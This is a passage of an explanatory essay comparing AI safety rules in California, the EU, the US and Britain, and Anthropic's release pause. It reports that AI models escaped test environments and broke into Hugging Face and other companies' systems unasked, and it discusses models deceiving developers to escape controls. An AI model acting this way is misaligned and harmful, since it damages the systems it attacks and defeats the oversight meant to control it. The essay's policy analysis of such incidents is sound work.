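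The study is a guide to carrying out the law and does not test whether the law has made anyone safer. Two of its authors, Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also worked on the report that inspired SB 53, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. They know the subject well but are not neutral judges of the approach.

OpenAI's models had already exposed the gap in incident reporting when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho reported that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That is consistent with the law's definitions, under which a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

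The same definitions leave out most misuse. Suppose criminals use one company's model in 1,000 separate attacks that each cause $2 million in damage. The total is $2 billion, twice the law's threshold, but no single attack comes near it. The company would not have to report any of them as a catastrophe, although a regulator would want to see such a pattern early.

Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He has a good case on reporting, because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if it had injured nobody. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the break-in, because a developer can write a careful protocol and still make a mistake in a test.

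On 18 November 2026 Newsom's administration published its recommendations. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that:

- the state set baseline standards for all AI companies;
- independent testers examine models during training and development as well as at release;
- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
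- the state be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

A shutdown mechanism was one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. The main change in two years was the evidence, because the administration could now cite dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited flaws in other companies' systems. Nobody had asked the models to attack those companies, so these were not strictly cases of misuse, but they show what the models could do for someone who asked. The recommendations have no force until the legislature acts on them.

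### A European code that names the principle

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before California passed SB 53, and the Act goes further. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to carry "systemic risk", meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. It is up to the company to argue that its model is an exception. Unless it succeeds, Article 55 requires it to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

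Those duties are broad, so the European Commission had experts write a code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. CSET calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) recognises the "important role" of the precautionary principle in one of its opening recitals, particularly where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment" of a systemic risk. The recital draws one practical consequence, which is that when companies identify risks, they should consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading.

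A company may therefore have to examine a danger on the basis of a forecast, even if no existing model poses it. The recital does not say that a forecast is enough to stop a release. Another recital requires measures to be proportionate to the risk, so the code pairs precaution with proportionality, as the Commission's guidelines did in 2000.

In practice a company that signs the code has to work through several steps:

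1. It divides each main risk into tiers, and says what safeguards each tier will require.
2. It estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and gives its reasons.
3. It runs quick tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance, such as a given amount of training.
4. Before putting the model on the market, it makes a full assessment and decides whether the risks are acceptable.
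5. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The company must also reassess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner after a serious incident or near miss. The second step is unusual among AI rules because it produces forecasts that someone can later check.

Most of this is about gathering evidence, but one of the code's recitals comes closer to a strong version of precaution. Under it, companies will often need to use at least the most advanced methods available, unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with simpler ones. Anthropic had applied similar reasoning two months earlier, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. The code softens the demand by letting each company propose its own standard of acceptable risk. It also encourages safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening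 a model's usefulness in medicine.

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would make companies' practices safer. But Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by Article 55 and has to show compliance in some other way.

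### Powers without much practice

The duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for each violation under SB 53.

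According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. But its unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

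The break-ins of 2026 were the first real test. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawyers were disputing whether the Act applied.

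The Act excludes research and testing of a model before it reaches the market, which is a difficulty because at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Under the code, however, companies also manage risks during development. A regulator could reasonably argue that a model that attacks a real company is no longer only being researched or tested, even if it has not been released.

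*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and civil society groups urged European leaders to support full enforcement. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had not yet shown how it would use its strongest powers against a frontier developer.

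An amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the Act. It moved the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for such systems inside regulated products will not apply until August 2028. Many European companies had asked for a delay because they did not yet know how to comply. Still, it is odd that the duties aimed at catastrophes nobody has seen took effect on time while the rules for hiring software were delayed, since researchers have documented discrimination by such software for years.

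### When the risks became definite enough

In an essay of June 2026, Amodei argues that the risks of frontier AI have become definite enough for binding rules. Anthropic had earlier supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because the risks were too vague to legislate against directly. Amodei's model is aviation, where an aircraft must pass technical tests before it carries passengers and the regulator can ground it later.

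Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

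This adds to an evidence-seeking rule what SB 53 lacks, a trigger that someone other than the developer can enforce.

Claude Mythos Preview is evidence for Amodei's case on cyberattacks, but he offers only a forecast for biological weapons and loss of control. In those two areas, testing is easier to justify than blocking, because it is worthwhile even when the danger is only a forecast. His proposal is largely consistent with this difference, since the government could not block anything without a bad test result.

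He is also less cautious about what people do with AI than about the models themselves. He worries that drug regulators will be too slow for the treatments AI helps discover, and wants them to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments. Sceptics of regulation could raise the same objection to his main proposal, since an agency for AI models might become just as slow.

Limiting the power to four dangers partly addresses Cochrane's fear of censorship and Kapoor and Narayanan's fear of general licensing. It does less to address the suspicion that a leading company benefits from rules its smaller rivals can hardly afford to follow, though a high threshold would exempt most of those rivals.

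### Self-policing in Washington

The US government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely.

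The accord is closest to the position of those who would rather not legislate yet. Its advantages are that companies could start at once and that no law has to be repealed if the controls prove useless. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

Newsom was harsher about Washington's approach, which he likened to letting the fox "guard the henhouse". He has his own law to promote, but his criticism has some support. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, the failure was that executives dismissed the warnings, and a promise without a penalty does little to prevent that. Outside evaluators might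 help if they can speak publicly, or go to an independent board, when executives ignore them.

### Britain's missing powers

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the world's best-regarded bodies for testing AI, but it has no frontier AI law to apply and depends on companies' cooperation. On 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee agreed a report four weeks later.

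The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps. The institute has no legal right to examine a model before release. Developers do not have to report incidents or provide evidence of safety in advance, and nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models. It thought ministers and Parliament should decide how much risk society accepts, which is the division of labour the European court set out in the Pfizer case.

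The committee's argument for acting is partly economic. It cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, and argues that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust. It therefore presents safety law as good for the economy, whereas critics usually object to its cost. The argument is plausible, but the committee's summary assumes that safety law would increase adoption, and more than a billion people already use AI even though most countries have no such law.

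The committee itself acknowledges a more practical objection, which is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's reach. Britain could keep a hosted model off its market, but it could not stop a foreign company from publishing one that Britons can download. This is partly why the committee is also seeking evidence on an international convention. Its recommendations are not binding, and the government has not yet decided which to adopt.

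### Anthropic's pause

By late November, Amodei (2026) wanted more than tests, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

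Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The release pause is a strong precaution because the company must be satisfied with the safeguards before it releases a model. The pause is also narrow, since Anthropic can continue smaller-scale research and people can keep using existing models.

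How much the pause protects the public depends on what Anthropic's rivals offer. If attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, the pause barely hinders them but still deprives honest customers of a tool. If Anthropic's next model would be well ahead of the others, holding it back keeps a new ability from criminals until rivals catch up. The company is therefore right to be most careful when it is ahead, even though waiting then costs it the most sales.

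Critics can fairly object that Anthropic itself decides whether the filters are good enough, without a deadline or an outside judge, and could change its mind under commercial pressure. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A single company's delay can make its own products safer but can hardly slow the whole field.

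### The measures compared

| Measure | Trigger | Burden of proof | Main cost | How easily undone | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Computing power and training cost | Developer had to take reasonable care; the state had to prove a violation | Audits, shutdown systems, possible delays | By repeal | Yearly, by the developer and an auditor |
| SB 53 | Computing power and, for the main duties, revenue | State must prove a violation | Documents and reports | By repeal | Yearly advice to legislators |
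| EU AI Act and code | Computing power | Company must justify its view that the risk is acceptable | Testing, security, possible loss of the market | Act: slowly; code: more easily | Company's framework, at least every 12 months |
| Amodei's June proposal | Computing power, then a bad test result | Outside testers must find an unacceptable risk | Testing, possible blocked release | A block can be lifted | None fixed in his outline |
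| White House accord | A company's signature | No legal burden on anyone | Evaluators and board time | At any time | Possible later laws |
| Commons committee's proposals | For legislation to define | Developer would supply evidence of safety before release | Testing, possible delays | By repeal, if enacted | For legislation to define |
| Anthropic's release pause | A new frontier model | Anthropic must satisfy itself | Lost sales, users who wait | At any time | When the filters improve |

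Almost all the legal measures use computing power as their first criterion, a crude measure that Wang and Barocas criticised. The EU's threshold is the clearest case of a rule stricter than the evidence justifies. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and years of public use have given little reason to fear a catastrophe from a model of that strength. The mistake is tolerable, much as Casper and colleagues argued, because it leads mainly to testing and paperwork rather than a ban.

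California's new recommendations go beyond their evidence. The recent break-ins came from a few frontier companies, so they are weak support for baseline standards that cover every AI company. The governor's own announcement describes a model designing its successor without human input as a scenario, and it is still only that. An emergency power to cap such development is defensible because it restricts nobody until officials use it, but a cap imposed now would be based on a forecast.

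Cybersecurity rules lag behind the evidence. Models have broken into real companies, and agencies in several countries have reported more attacks by people using AI. Yet Britain does not require such incidents to be reported, the White House accord has no penalties, and SB 53 did not cover the best-known break-in of the year. California could close part of that gap with little added burden by requiring a report whenever a model enters a system without the system owner's permission, even if no one is hurt. It could also require developers to count the attacks in which customers used their models, including those far too small to qualify as catastrophes.
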